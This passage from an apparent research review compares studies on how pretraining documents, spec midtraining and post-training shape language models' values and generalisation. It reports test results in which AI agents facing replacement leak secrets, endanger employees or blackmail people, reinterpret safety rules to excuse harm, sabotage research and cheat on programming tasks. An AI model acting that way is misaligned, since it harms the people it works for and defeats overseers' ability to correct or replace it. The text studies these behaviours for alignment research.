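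An arrow from the centre of a model's answers to the centre of the human answers describes the model's position. The angle is the arrow's direction, and the distance is its length. Comparing the angles before and after instruction tuning shows how far the arrow turned.

| Model | Angle before and after | Change in angle | Distance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.5° to 10.9° | 1.4° | 4.02 to 3.84 |
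| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1° to 12.6° | 6.5° | 1.70 to 7.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.0° to 89.4° | 81.4° | 2.35 to 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8° to 82.8° | 66.0° | 4.89 to 6.18 |

The arrow turned by less than 7 degrees in all the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models for which both versions were available, but by 81 degrees in the smallest Llama 3.2. Zhang and colleagues highlight a figure of 89 degrees, which is that model's angle after tuning and so isn't comparable with the changes of under 7 degrees.

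A model's angle can be large even when its values change little. Llama 3.1 8B started 1.70 units from the human centre and ended 7.74 away, so it must have moved at least 6 units, although its arrow barely turned. Llama 3.2 1B can't have moved more than 3.2 units, the sum of its two distances, but it ended very close to the human centre, where a small move turns the arrow a lot. UMAP also distorts distances and directions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

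In these measurements, instruction tuning moved some models' value profiles a long way, but not all. Llama 2 7B's profile barely changed in angle or distance. Among the Qwen 3 models, the change in angle ranged from about 5 to 57 degrees. If post-training decides a model's values, it sometimes appears to leave them roughly where pretraining put them, at least as this survey measures them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to shift each of the ten values in two instruction-tuned models, using prompts, step-by-step reasoning, SFT and DPO. In 19 of the 20 cases, at least one of these methods moved the value enough to meet their criterion. The exception was tradition in Qwen2.5 7B, which they classified as locked by pretraining. But SFT moved it by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so "locked" seems too strong.

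### Whether only the surface changes

Post-training might change a model's answers without changing its underlying tendencies. Elasticity could then suggest that those tendencies persisted through post-training.

*Value Drifts* is open to this objection because it measured stances from short written answers. A model that has learned to begin every answer about immigration with a disclaimer would count as neutral, even if it consistently favoured one side when drafting a policy. The stances mostly persisted through preference optimization on answers that differed little in values, which is some evidence that they don't fade at once. But this was not a hard test, because PPO and DPO are designed to keep the model close to its fine-tuned version.

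The objection is strongest against the large changes in angle. When Zhang and colleagues asked the tuned Llama 3.2 1B to think step by step, its angle fell from 89.4 degrees to 2.2, close to the base model's 8.0. This model was so near the human centre that a small shift could have caused that change. The 3B model is better evidence because it was further from the centre. Its angle fell from 82.8 degrees to 14.4, close to its base model's 16.8.

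This is nearly the reverse of a language learner's backsliding, since these models were closer to their old direction when they had time to reason. Even then, their profiles differed from their old ones. With reasoning, the 3B model was 1.8 units from the human centre, while its base model had been 4.9 units away.

The pattern of sycophancy is harder to dismiss as a superficial change. If post-training had only made a model slightly more or less agreeable in general, yielding would have shifted by about the same amount in every story, and the base model's results would still have predicted which stories produced the most. They did not, so post-training must have changed how the stories ranked.

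Huang and Cai also checked whether the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, contained information that did not show in its answers. Adding measurements of its internal activity removed a further 18 per cent of the error, for a total of about 21 per cent, still far below the 85 per cent removed using Tülu 3's own DPO checkpoint. But they measured activity only in the earlier models, not the released one, so the base model's tendencies could still exist inside Tülu 3 without affecting these verdicts.

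One test in the Gemini comparison recorded what the models did with a programming task as well as what they wrote, so the comparison relies only partly on their written answers. The comparison did not test whether the behaviour would persist after further training.

If a value is a stable tendency in a model's choices, post-training that reliably changes those choices has changed the model's values, whatever else the model retains from pretraining. The objection matters when the choices revert, as they partly did when the Llama 3.2 models reasoned. The evidence that post-training decides how a model ordinarily behaves is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it decides how the model behaves after more training or in unusual conditions.

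### Learning from examples without a rule

Even the strongest of these results do not show that stated rules work. The Llama models became neutral on immigration by imitating thousands of answers on many subjects, without any rule about staying neutral on it.

In language-learning terms, this is closer to picking up a regularity from examples than to DeKeyser's skill practice, which begins with a stated rule. The parallel is only an inference, and the examples may contain some rules. A chatbot that declines to discuss politics may explain that an AI should not take sides, and a model trained to imitate the refusal is also trained on the explanation. To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the rest of the answers, researchers would have to train one model on the full answers and another on the same answers without the explanations, which none of these studies did.

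## The view that stated reasons decide what examples teach

A model trained on a chat in which an assistant declines to take sides on immigration could learn to stay neutral on politics, to avoid any subject that upsets people, or just to open with a disclaimer. Each habit would produce the same chat, so more chats like it would not distinguish between them. On the third view, what a model has read about the reasons for a behaviour determines which lesson it learns.

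Marks and colleagues' idea of fine-tuning as updating on evidence makes the argument more precise. Suppose two values, A and B, could both explain a set of examples. Then:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × (probability of the examples under A / probability of the examples under B)

If both values predict the examples equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many examples there are. A document that had already raised the odds of A to 9 to 1 would therefore have a lasting effect. But even a few examples that fit B much better than A could outweigh the document. Actual training is messier, since a network may also drift towards whichever habit is easiest to learn.

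Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into the problem when it tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash to take a sensible amount of initiative. The team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification because the user's question was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification constantly, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The examples fitted the rule "always ask" as well as they fitted "ask when the question is vague".

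### Giving the reasons first

Model spec midtraining is meant to keep a model from learning the wrong lessons from examples. Li and colleagues first train the model to predict synthetic documents about a spec and its reasons, then fine-tune it on chats that show the behaviour. They hope the model will have learned the reason for a behaviour before it learns to produce it.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers wrote chats in which an assistant expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. One spec explained them by affordability, and another by pro-American values. The researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

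The models differed when asked about things other than cheese. The model given the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The model given the pro-America documents more often took pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning was identical, so the documents must have caused the difference.

This doesn't yet show that the documents changed what the cheese chats taught. A model trained on many documents about affordability might favour cheap trains regardless of what it learns from the cheese chats. Li and colleagues therefore trained some models on the documents and general instruction data, but no cheese chats. These models followed the value less in new areas than models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats, as the third view predicts.

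*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how much the documents and the chats reinforced each other:

interaction = (score with documents and chats − score with documents only) − (score with chats only − score with neither)

Suppose a model with neither kind of training picks the affordable item 50 per cent of the time. The chats alone raise this to 52 per cent, the documents alone to 60, and both together to 75. The chats add 15 points after the documents but only 2 without them, so the interaction is 13 points. If both together had reached only 62 per cent, the interaction would be zero, because the documents and the chats would each have had their own separate effect. The results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were:

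| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 (−0.08 to 0.00) | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) |
| Gemma | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) |
| OLMo | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Qwen | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.02) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.26) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Granite | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |

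Six of the twelve figures are clearly positive, one is barely positive, and the other five could be zero. Llama showed the largest effect for pro-American values and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. It is hard to see why a general ability to learn from reasons would work for one value and not the other.

Even a positive interaction may not support the view. OLMo's interaction for pro-American values is clearly positive, but after reading the pro-America documents, the model was less pro-American with the cheese chats than without them. The interaction is positive only because the chats lowered the score even more in the model that hadn't read the documents. Here the documents seem to have limited a side effect of the chats rather than given the chats a new meaning.

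The replication makes the cheese result look fragile but doesn't refute it. Some of the original data and scoring code was not public, and the replication used one training run per condition, while Li and colleagues used four.

The same paper has a cleaner experiment, set in an invented world whose rules the model could not have learned in pretraining. An AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One model trained on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crews. Another trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which requires crews to be qualified and gives priority to those that have had the least work that year. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 assignments in which the two methods lead to the same choice of crews.

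In new cases where the methods disagreed, the model with the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the model with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Both were versions of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. Smaller models showed the same pattern, except that the documents did not affect the smallest, which has 4 billion parameters.

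The experiment shows that a document can determine which rule a model learns from perfectly ambiguous examples. But real post-training data is rarely that ambiguous. The charter also gives a rule rather than a reason, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining a rule would work better than just stating it.

### An agent that learns it will be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a test of more serious misbehaviour. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The researchers measured how often it did so.

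The spec for this experiment explains how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. It also argues that a model can rarely be certain enough of the facts to justify causing harm for a good end, and it uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The fine-tuning chats are single exchanges with a user, so the test is well outside the training data. It involves tools and long documents, the model has to discover the temptation for itself, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement.

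*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* measured the same models again. Its figures are in brackets.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents, then chats with written reasoning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

Li and colleagues report that neither the documents nor the chats came close to the combined result on their own. That is clearly true of Qwen2.5, where the chats alone left the rate at almost half. It is less clear for Qwen3, where the chats produced most of the reduction and the documents lowered the rate only from 14 per cent to 7, or to 11 in the second measurement. Both models had also had ordinary post-training before they were trained on the documents, so the documents modified an existing assistant.

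For the chats with written reasoning, Li and colleagues copied the SFT stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment but not the RL that follows it, so these figures don't show that documents beat the full method. OpenAI says in its account of the Model Spec that such techniques help with unintended generalisation but don't completely solve it.

In both models, training on documents and then on chats without written reasoning worked better than training only on chats with written reasoning. This could be useful for monitoring, because developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, and training the reasoning directly may only teach the model to make it look good. Training on documents might improve the reasoning without that risk.

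The documents also reduced the number of chats needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, training on the documents first gave a similar result with about 40 times fewer chats. At that rate, 2,000 chats after the documents would give roughly the same result as 80,000 without them. On Qwen3, the documents reduced the number needed by a factor of about 60 for chats without reasoning and 10 for chats with it. These figures don't count the training on the documents, and they come from one training run per condition.

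When trained on enough chats that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, and both versions rarely did harm. The test may have become too easy to show a difference. The result would also make sense if the documents and the chats were teaching the same thing. Written reasoning contains reasons too, so a model that has read enough of it may have little left to learn from a document.

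### Reasons inside the examples

Kutasov and colleagues came close to comparing the same good behaviour with and without an explanation. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining unethical shortcuts, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The transcripts closely resembled the test scenarios, but the training reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent.

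The researchers then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, which they deleted before training. The assistant still behaved well every time but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. With the most effective instruction, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the gap.

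This is the best evidence that reasons add something to good examples, though it does not isolate their effect. The most effective instruction told the model to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The resulting transcripts may have expressed different values as well as more reasons. To measure how much of the improvement depended on the explanations, an experimenter could remove them from the better transcripts and train another model on what remains.

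In a second dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1 per cent. Reaching that rate with scenarios like the test took about 85 million tokens. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the advice to fit it better. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than before training.

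Even unrevised advice about a dilemma nearly always includes some reasons. If any reasons were enough, that advice should have helped more. It seems to matter which reasons the model reads and how good they are, although the rewriting may have improved the advice in other ways too.

Examples had a larger role in Google DeepMind's trial on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short document listing good traits and made two kinds of training data from it. The first was imitation web pages, emails and research papers about a Gemini that has the traits. The second was chats, mostly advice on difficult situations, in which the assistant showed a trait without mentioning the document. The tests differed from these chats. In one test, the model played a therapist while another model, posing as a deluded client, tried to get it to endorse the delusions. In another, an automated auditor spent five turns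 trying to make the model violate a trait.

According to Google DeepMind, the chats improved results on all the alignment tests and the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the benefit of the chats. But the team worked with the documents for weeks before getting a positive result, and training on them often damaged the model's other abilities. For this model, at least, good examples seem to have been more dependable than descriptions.

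The team's experience offers some support for giving reasons. Its most successful document explained how to trade the traits off against one another and when not to follow them, whereas a bare list led to stories that forced a trait into situations where it didn't belong. The team also planned each training document around what the model did, how it did it and why this showed the trait. But the team changed many things at once without testing them separately, so any of the other changes could explain the results.

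### Bare rules, more rules and reasons

Even if reasons help, a developer has to decide how much of a spec to devote to them. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values and motives behind each one, and the third broke each rule into many subrules and was about as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on equal amounts of material about each spec and gave the models the email-agent test.

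Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules, so the comparison doesn't show that developers should always prefer reasons to more detailed rules. Reasons had the clearest advantage in reducing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to excuse a harmful action. For example, a model with a rule to protect the company might decide that the company needs protection from the manager who wants to replace the model.

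On Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20 per cent with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. On Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. This is probably because a rule can be ambiguous in the same way as an example. "Protect the company" fits several purposes, and a model under pressure can read it in whichever way justifies its action. Subrules prevent particular misreadings, while a reason may prevent many at once. But the figures come from the models' written reasoning, so they partly measure how models justify an action rather than whether they take it.

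Li and colleagues connect this comparison to a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanation, in the hope that a model with good values and judgement can work out what to do when no rule applies. OpenAI's Model Spec has relied more on explicit rules. The argument for rules is that a model in an unfamiliar situation may be able to interpret its values to justify almost any action.

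OpenAI defends rules partly by pointing to the limits of models. A model may not be intelligent enough to derive the right behaviour from a principle. For example, OpenAI used to have a rule that models should show their work on difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do this through RL. A model also has access only to the current conversation, which usually doesn't show who the user is or what other safeguards exist. A specific rule can reflect facts that are missing from the conversation.

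OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone cannot settle what trade-offs a model should make, because people disagree about them. Written rules give the public something to criticise and let the company check whether a model is behaving as intended. No experiment on generalisation could refute this argument, because even if models learned better from reasons, a developer might still want precise rules that people could hold it to.

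The contrast between the two documents is also a matter of degree. OpenAI's spec contains firm rules, defaults that users can change, lists of considerations for borderline cases, and paired examples of good and bad answers. In one pair, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. A reader learns more about the intended principle from both answers than from the good one alone.

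The revision of October 2026 moved OpenAI's spec somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach. OpenAI explains that models increasingly need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also removed much of its detailed guidance on style and added a section on inferring from context what people want. But the new spec still has a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

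Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same answer. Such examples can't teach a reader or a model what to do when those considerations conflict. As in the cheese problem, if a model should refuse a request because it is dangerous, illegal and dishonest, the example doesn't show which of these reasons would be enough by itself. A spec needs either examples in which the considerations point different ways or an explanation of which matters most.

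### Explanation or extra exposure

Documents about a spec add reasons to the training data, but they also add a lot of text in which an AI behaves well. In the email-agent experiment, 41 million tokens were about an AI that might be shut down, which was also the subject of the test. Some of the improvement may have come from repeated exposure to calm, cooperative AIs. The comparison between the three specs controls for this better than the other experiments do, because each model trained on an equal amount of material about the same rules.

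*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* offers another way to separate description from demonstration. Seven clauses of the invented charter could determine which crew to choose. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. All models learned those five from the examples, whether or not they had been trained on the documents. For the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

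The documents taught something that the fine-tuning examples didn't, but not reliably. Many of the documents contained worked cases in which a clerk applied a clause. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two clauses with descriptions of the same length, the benefit shrank in both models. At least part of the apparent learning from descriptions therefore came from examples inside the documents. Similarly, nearly all of the Kalamang grammar book's usefulness came from its translated sentences.

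But this is a hard test for the third view, because the charter's clauses are fairly arbitrary. Nobody could deduce from five of them that crews with more recorded deferrals come first in certain ties. The documents also present exact obedience to the charter as the clerk's purpose, which gives the model nothing more general to reason from. If all seven clauses in a spec followed from a single stated aim, such as sharing work fairly, a model might do better on the two it never saw in an example.

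The wording of a text can matter as well as its content. For *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, such as one trapped in a ventilation shaft. The passages in each pair differed in one of ten features, including moral vocabulary, emotion, certainty and sensory detail. They fine-tuned two small base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on either 100 passages with a given feature or the 100 matching passages without it.

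They tested each model on 50 questions with two prepared answers. Both answers acknowledged the harm to animals and used mostly the same words, but only one drew a pro-welfare conclusion. This prevented a model from scoring well just because it had become familiar with words such as "suffering". The measure was:

preference = average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer − average log-probability per token of the other answer

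Before fine-tuning, Llama's preference was 0.77, meaning it gave the pro-welfare answer roughly 2.2 times as much probability per token as the other answer. The table shows how much higher or lower the preference was after training on passages with a feature than after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.19 | +0.01 (not significant) |
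| Moral vocabulary | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Story structure | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Severe harm | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Hedging | −0.14 | −0.10 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that text teaches a position better by asserting it than by describing a scene. The result for moral vocabulary fits this well. In one pair of passages, the first calls rescuing trapped animals a moral duty, and the second calls it a protocol that prevents obstruction and contamination. Both give a reason for the same action, but the moral one increased the model's concern for animals more.

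The other features fit this view less well. The passages about certainty contain factual claims, such as whether sensors have confirmed that an animal is in the shaft, and no moral position. Story structure also helped, although a story describes a scene. Sensory detail had the expected negative effect, but that effect was among the smallest on Llama.

The study is also better evidence about preserving a value than about teaching one, because both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer to 48 of the 50 questions. On Llama, only three kinds of passage raised the preference above its starting point, and the highest score was 0.89, after moral vocabulary. Most of the others lowered it. Some of these had features that are counted as helpful in the table because the matching passages lowered the preference further. Fine-tuning a small model on 100 short passages may do some damage whatever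 they contain, and a clear moral position seems to limit or outweigh that damage.

Ellis's weak interface, in which a rule helps by changing what a learner gets from later examples, is the second language theory closest to the third view. The interaction in the cheese experiment directly measures such an effect, and about half of the results show it. But the mechanism would have to be different, because Ellis's learners miss an unstressed ending until someone points it out, whereas the preference for cream cheese is the most obvious thing about the chats. The documents give a reason for a pattern the model could hardly miss, so they affect interpretation more than noticing. Li and colleagues always put the documents first, so they did not test the prediction from Ellis's account that an explanation helps more before the examples than after them.

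The evidence on behaviour also comes from a narrow set of tests. Li and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues and Google DeepMind all used versions of the scenario in which an AI agent can do harm to protect itself or its goals. Kutasov and colleagues and Google DeepMind found improvements on other tests too, but each worked with its own company's models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found no clear benefit in more realistic chats and agent tasks, though it used general documents about AI behaviour rather than a spec.

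## Whether values learned before post-training survive it

OpenAI's negative result is surprising because it used documents from Tice and colleagues, who had found that the documents greatly changed a small model's choices and that most of the change survived post-training. But two studies of compassion for animals found that what a model learned from documents could fade within a few thousand unrelated training examples. In all of these experiments, the later training was meant to teach something else, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems, rather than the opposite value. Post-training probably does not address many of the values that a model picks up from text, since no developer can write examples about everything.

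### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

Web text contains many stories and articles about AIs that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on this text makes a model more likely to act the same way when told it is an AI, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI.

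The first model trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on web text from which the researchers had removed documents about AI, using a list of keywords. They removed any document that named a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, used a technical term such as "large language models", or combined a word like "robot" with a word like "deceives". This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. The third and fourth models trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AIs behave badly in the third model's synthetic documents and well in the fourth's.

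The synthetic documents closely resembled the test questions. Of the 4,174 forced-choice questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these questions, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and makes the aligned choice, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents ranged from news reports to film plots, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook material and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

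The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the first model's 45 per cent is weak evidence that it prefers to misbehave. The 9 per cent shows a clear preference against misbehaving. That preference carried over to the held-out questions, although this was not a very demanding test, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The misaligned stories made no difference to the results on the held-out questions.

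Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. This makes sense if the model needs some idea of what an AI would do in a situation like the one in the question, because a model that has hardly encountered AI in its training text lacks good examples as well as bad ones.

### The same models after post-training

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. This training included safety examples, but they were mostly about users asking for something dangerous or toxic, not AIs deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown. Post-training therefore didn't contradict what the model trained on the aligned stories had learned from them, but it did little to repeat it.

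The researchers also trained two groups of models that received the stories late. One group received them only during midtraining, the last 9 per cent of base training. The other received them after midtraining, in an extra stage of a billion tokens that was half stories and half repeated midtraining text. Both groups trained on the same 500 million tokens of stories, while the models that had stories throughout trained on about 5.5 billion. The table gives the rates on the article questions. For the last two columns, the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an AI assistant, or a "helpful, honest, and harmless" one.

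| Text about AI | Before post-training | After, "AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned stories throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Aligned stories in midtraining | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Aligned stories in the extra stage | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| Misaligned stories throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned stories in midtraining | 67% | 47% | 42% |
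| Misaligned stories in the extra stage | 74% | 48% | 43% |

The simplest way to measure survival is to compare each model's distance from the ordinary one before and after post-training:

share surviving = difference from the ordinary model after / difference before

The base models' prompts also told them that they were an AI, so the "AI assistant" column is the fairest comparison. For aligned stories throughout, the share of the effect that survived post-training is (41 − 12) / (45 − 9), or about 81 per cent. With the other prompt it is lower, about 69 per cent, because that prompt improves the ordinary model too.

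Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' scores generally stayed where post-training had left them, whereas elasticity predicts that they will drift back towards those of the base models. This is evidence against a general pull towards pretraining, at least for training unrelated to the behaviour in question.

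### Whether it matters when the stories come

Before post-training, stories had a larger effect the later they appeared in training. Afterwards, there was no clear ranking by timing. With the "AI assistant" prompt, aligned stories throughout training did best, but the extra stage was only 2 points behind with an eleventh of the material. With the other prompt, the two were level. When the researchers repeated the comparison without a system prompt, on text with other material about AI removed, the extra stage did better, at 12 per cent against 16 (lower is better).

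On the early-exposure view, stories spread throughout pretraining should have a more lasting effect. The results give this some support, since 81 per cent of those stories' effect survived, compared with 54 per cent for midtraining and 61 per cent for the extra stage. But the late versions had lower rates to begin with, and a rate that starts at 1 per cent can hardly change except by rising. There were also far more early stories. To test timing properly, researchers would have to give every model the same number of stories.

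Apart from its timing, the extra stage differed from the others because stories made up half of its text instead of 1 per cent, and because the researchers raised the learning rate again at the start. Each story therefore probably changed the weights more, which may be why the effect outlasted that of midtraining on the same 500 million tokens. Developers can get most of the effect by training an existing base model on added documents, without repeating pretraining. For this reason, Geodesic Research, the Cambridge organisation behind the experiment, has since moved away from full pretraining runs.

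Misaligned stories that came late had a less lasting effect. About a quarter of it survived post-training, perhaps because even general safety training slightly counteracts them. More surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned stories throughout ended below the ordinary model, at 21 per cent against 34 per cent with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. It was also lower with every other prompt and on the held-out questions.

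Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns early what misbehaviour looks like is easier to train out of misbehaving, as earlier work found with toxic text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's rate of misbehaviour also fell sharply near the start of midtraining, before any post-training, although the proportion of misaligned stories had not changed. They looked for a mistake in their set-up that would explain this drop and found no obvious one. They trained only one model per condition, since each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and their error bars show variation between prompts, not between training runs. A second run might not repeat the result, so it would be unwise to start adding misaligned stories to pretraining data because of it.

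### The same stories in a larger model

OpenAI tested the idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one version of the model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned stories and another on the same amount of misaligned ones. A third version skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with rewards based on answers that a program could check. They left out safety training so that it would not hide or strengthen the stories' effect.

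On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the version trained on aligned stories did best and the one trained on misaligned stories did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions chose the aligned action much more often than the small models had.

The researchers then used seven chat tests that were less like the stories. One measured compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, and another measured deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations. On five of the seven, models trained on stories about good AIs scored similarly to models trained on stories about bad ones. Models trained on the aligned stories did better on a blackmail scenario in which the model faces replacement, while those trained on the misaligned stories did better on a set of difficult questions about human wellbeing.

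On every chat test, the model trained on either kind of story behaved at least as well as the version trained without stories. OpenAI tentatively suggests that training on any text about AI alignment makes the subject more prominent for the model, however the AI in the story behaves. The result resembles the odd one Tice and colleagues got with misaligned stories, and two independent results make the effect a little more credible. But in the small models, the late misaligned stories clearly made behavior worse, so the effect can't be general.

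In the agent tests, the model either had tools and a chance to break rules secretly, or was given programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The version trained on the aligned stories did best on some of these tests and worst on another, and the three versions did not differ significantly on average. Additional RL improved behaviour on most of the chat tests, and it had a larger effect than the stories across the chat and agent tests overall.

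### Why the two experiments disagree

The designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini, already pretrained |
| Amount of stories | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens, late |
| Mixing | 1% of the text, or half of it in the extra stage | Stories only |
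| Post-training | SFT and DPO, including some safety examples | SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, with no safety training |
| Way of answering | Chose an option directly | Reasoned before answering or acting |
| Tests of behaviour | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The difference in tests explains much of the difference in results. On the only test they share, the experiments agree about the direction of the effect. Tice and colleagues did not run chat or agent tests like OpenAI's because their models were too weak for long tasks with tools. If they could have run those tests, they might have found the same thing as OpenAI.

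Their own results suggest that they would. Before post-training, the model trained on aligned stories scored lower than the ordinary one on a personality questionnaire's measures of manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. Midtraining on general fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than midtraining on documents that matched the questions. The effect was therefore strongest, and lasted best, where the test resembled the documents. OpenAI's blackmail result fits this pattern, since writing about AI safety often describes an AI that faces replacement.

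The kind of post-training may also matter. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* trained its AI clerk, which assigns crews to trading voyages, on assignments that fitted both the charter and the profit motive. After SFT, the earlier documents about the charter raised the share of charter-following choices by about 34 percentage points. After RL without written reasoning, the documents raised it by only about 8 points, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew, although nothing in the RL rewarded profit over the charter. When the model could reason first, RL reduced the documents' effect only slightly. OpenAI's model did reason, so this is at best a partial explanation for its result.

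RL doesn't always weaken the effect. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent with documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories of AIs that follow it, and report that improvements of this kind persisted through RL. Their documents described Claude's character specifically. Anthropic's RL also normally includes tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which OpenAI's RL did not have, and these tasks might reinforce what the documents taught.

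The amount of text is a weaker explanation. OpenAI says that 340 million tokens may be too few, but Tice and colleagues got a lasting effect from 500 million. OpenAI's model had probably trained on far more text beforehand, which would make the stories a smaller share of the total. Even so, the stories affected the model's answers to questions that resembled them.

Mixing stories with other text could matter because a model trained only on stories may learn to produce that kind of text without connecting it to anything else. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that spreading specialist text through general data helps a model generalise, since no training step then consists mostly of specialist text. But in Tice and colleagues' experiment, the effects of aligned stories lasted better when the stories made up half the text than when they made up 1 per cent. More dilution is evidently not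 always better, although neither group compared mixed and unmixed stories directly.

Finally, OpenAI's models already behaved well on the two-option questions, so the stories had less to improve. A useful follow-up would apply each kind of post-training to the same set of models and run all the tests on the results. If the effect disappeared from the chat tests after SFT alone, the cause would be how much those tests differ from the stories. If it disappeared only after RL, the cause would be RL. Geodesic Research now accepts that, with the post-training that commercial developers use, alignment pretraining is not "a one-size-fits-all solution". It is studying whether models can start RL with habits that are harder to change.

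### Habits that survive in the gaps

An unwanted tendency can survive post-training for the same reason as a wanted one. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. The models behaved well in chats, but when tested as agents with tools, they sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research.

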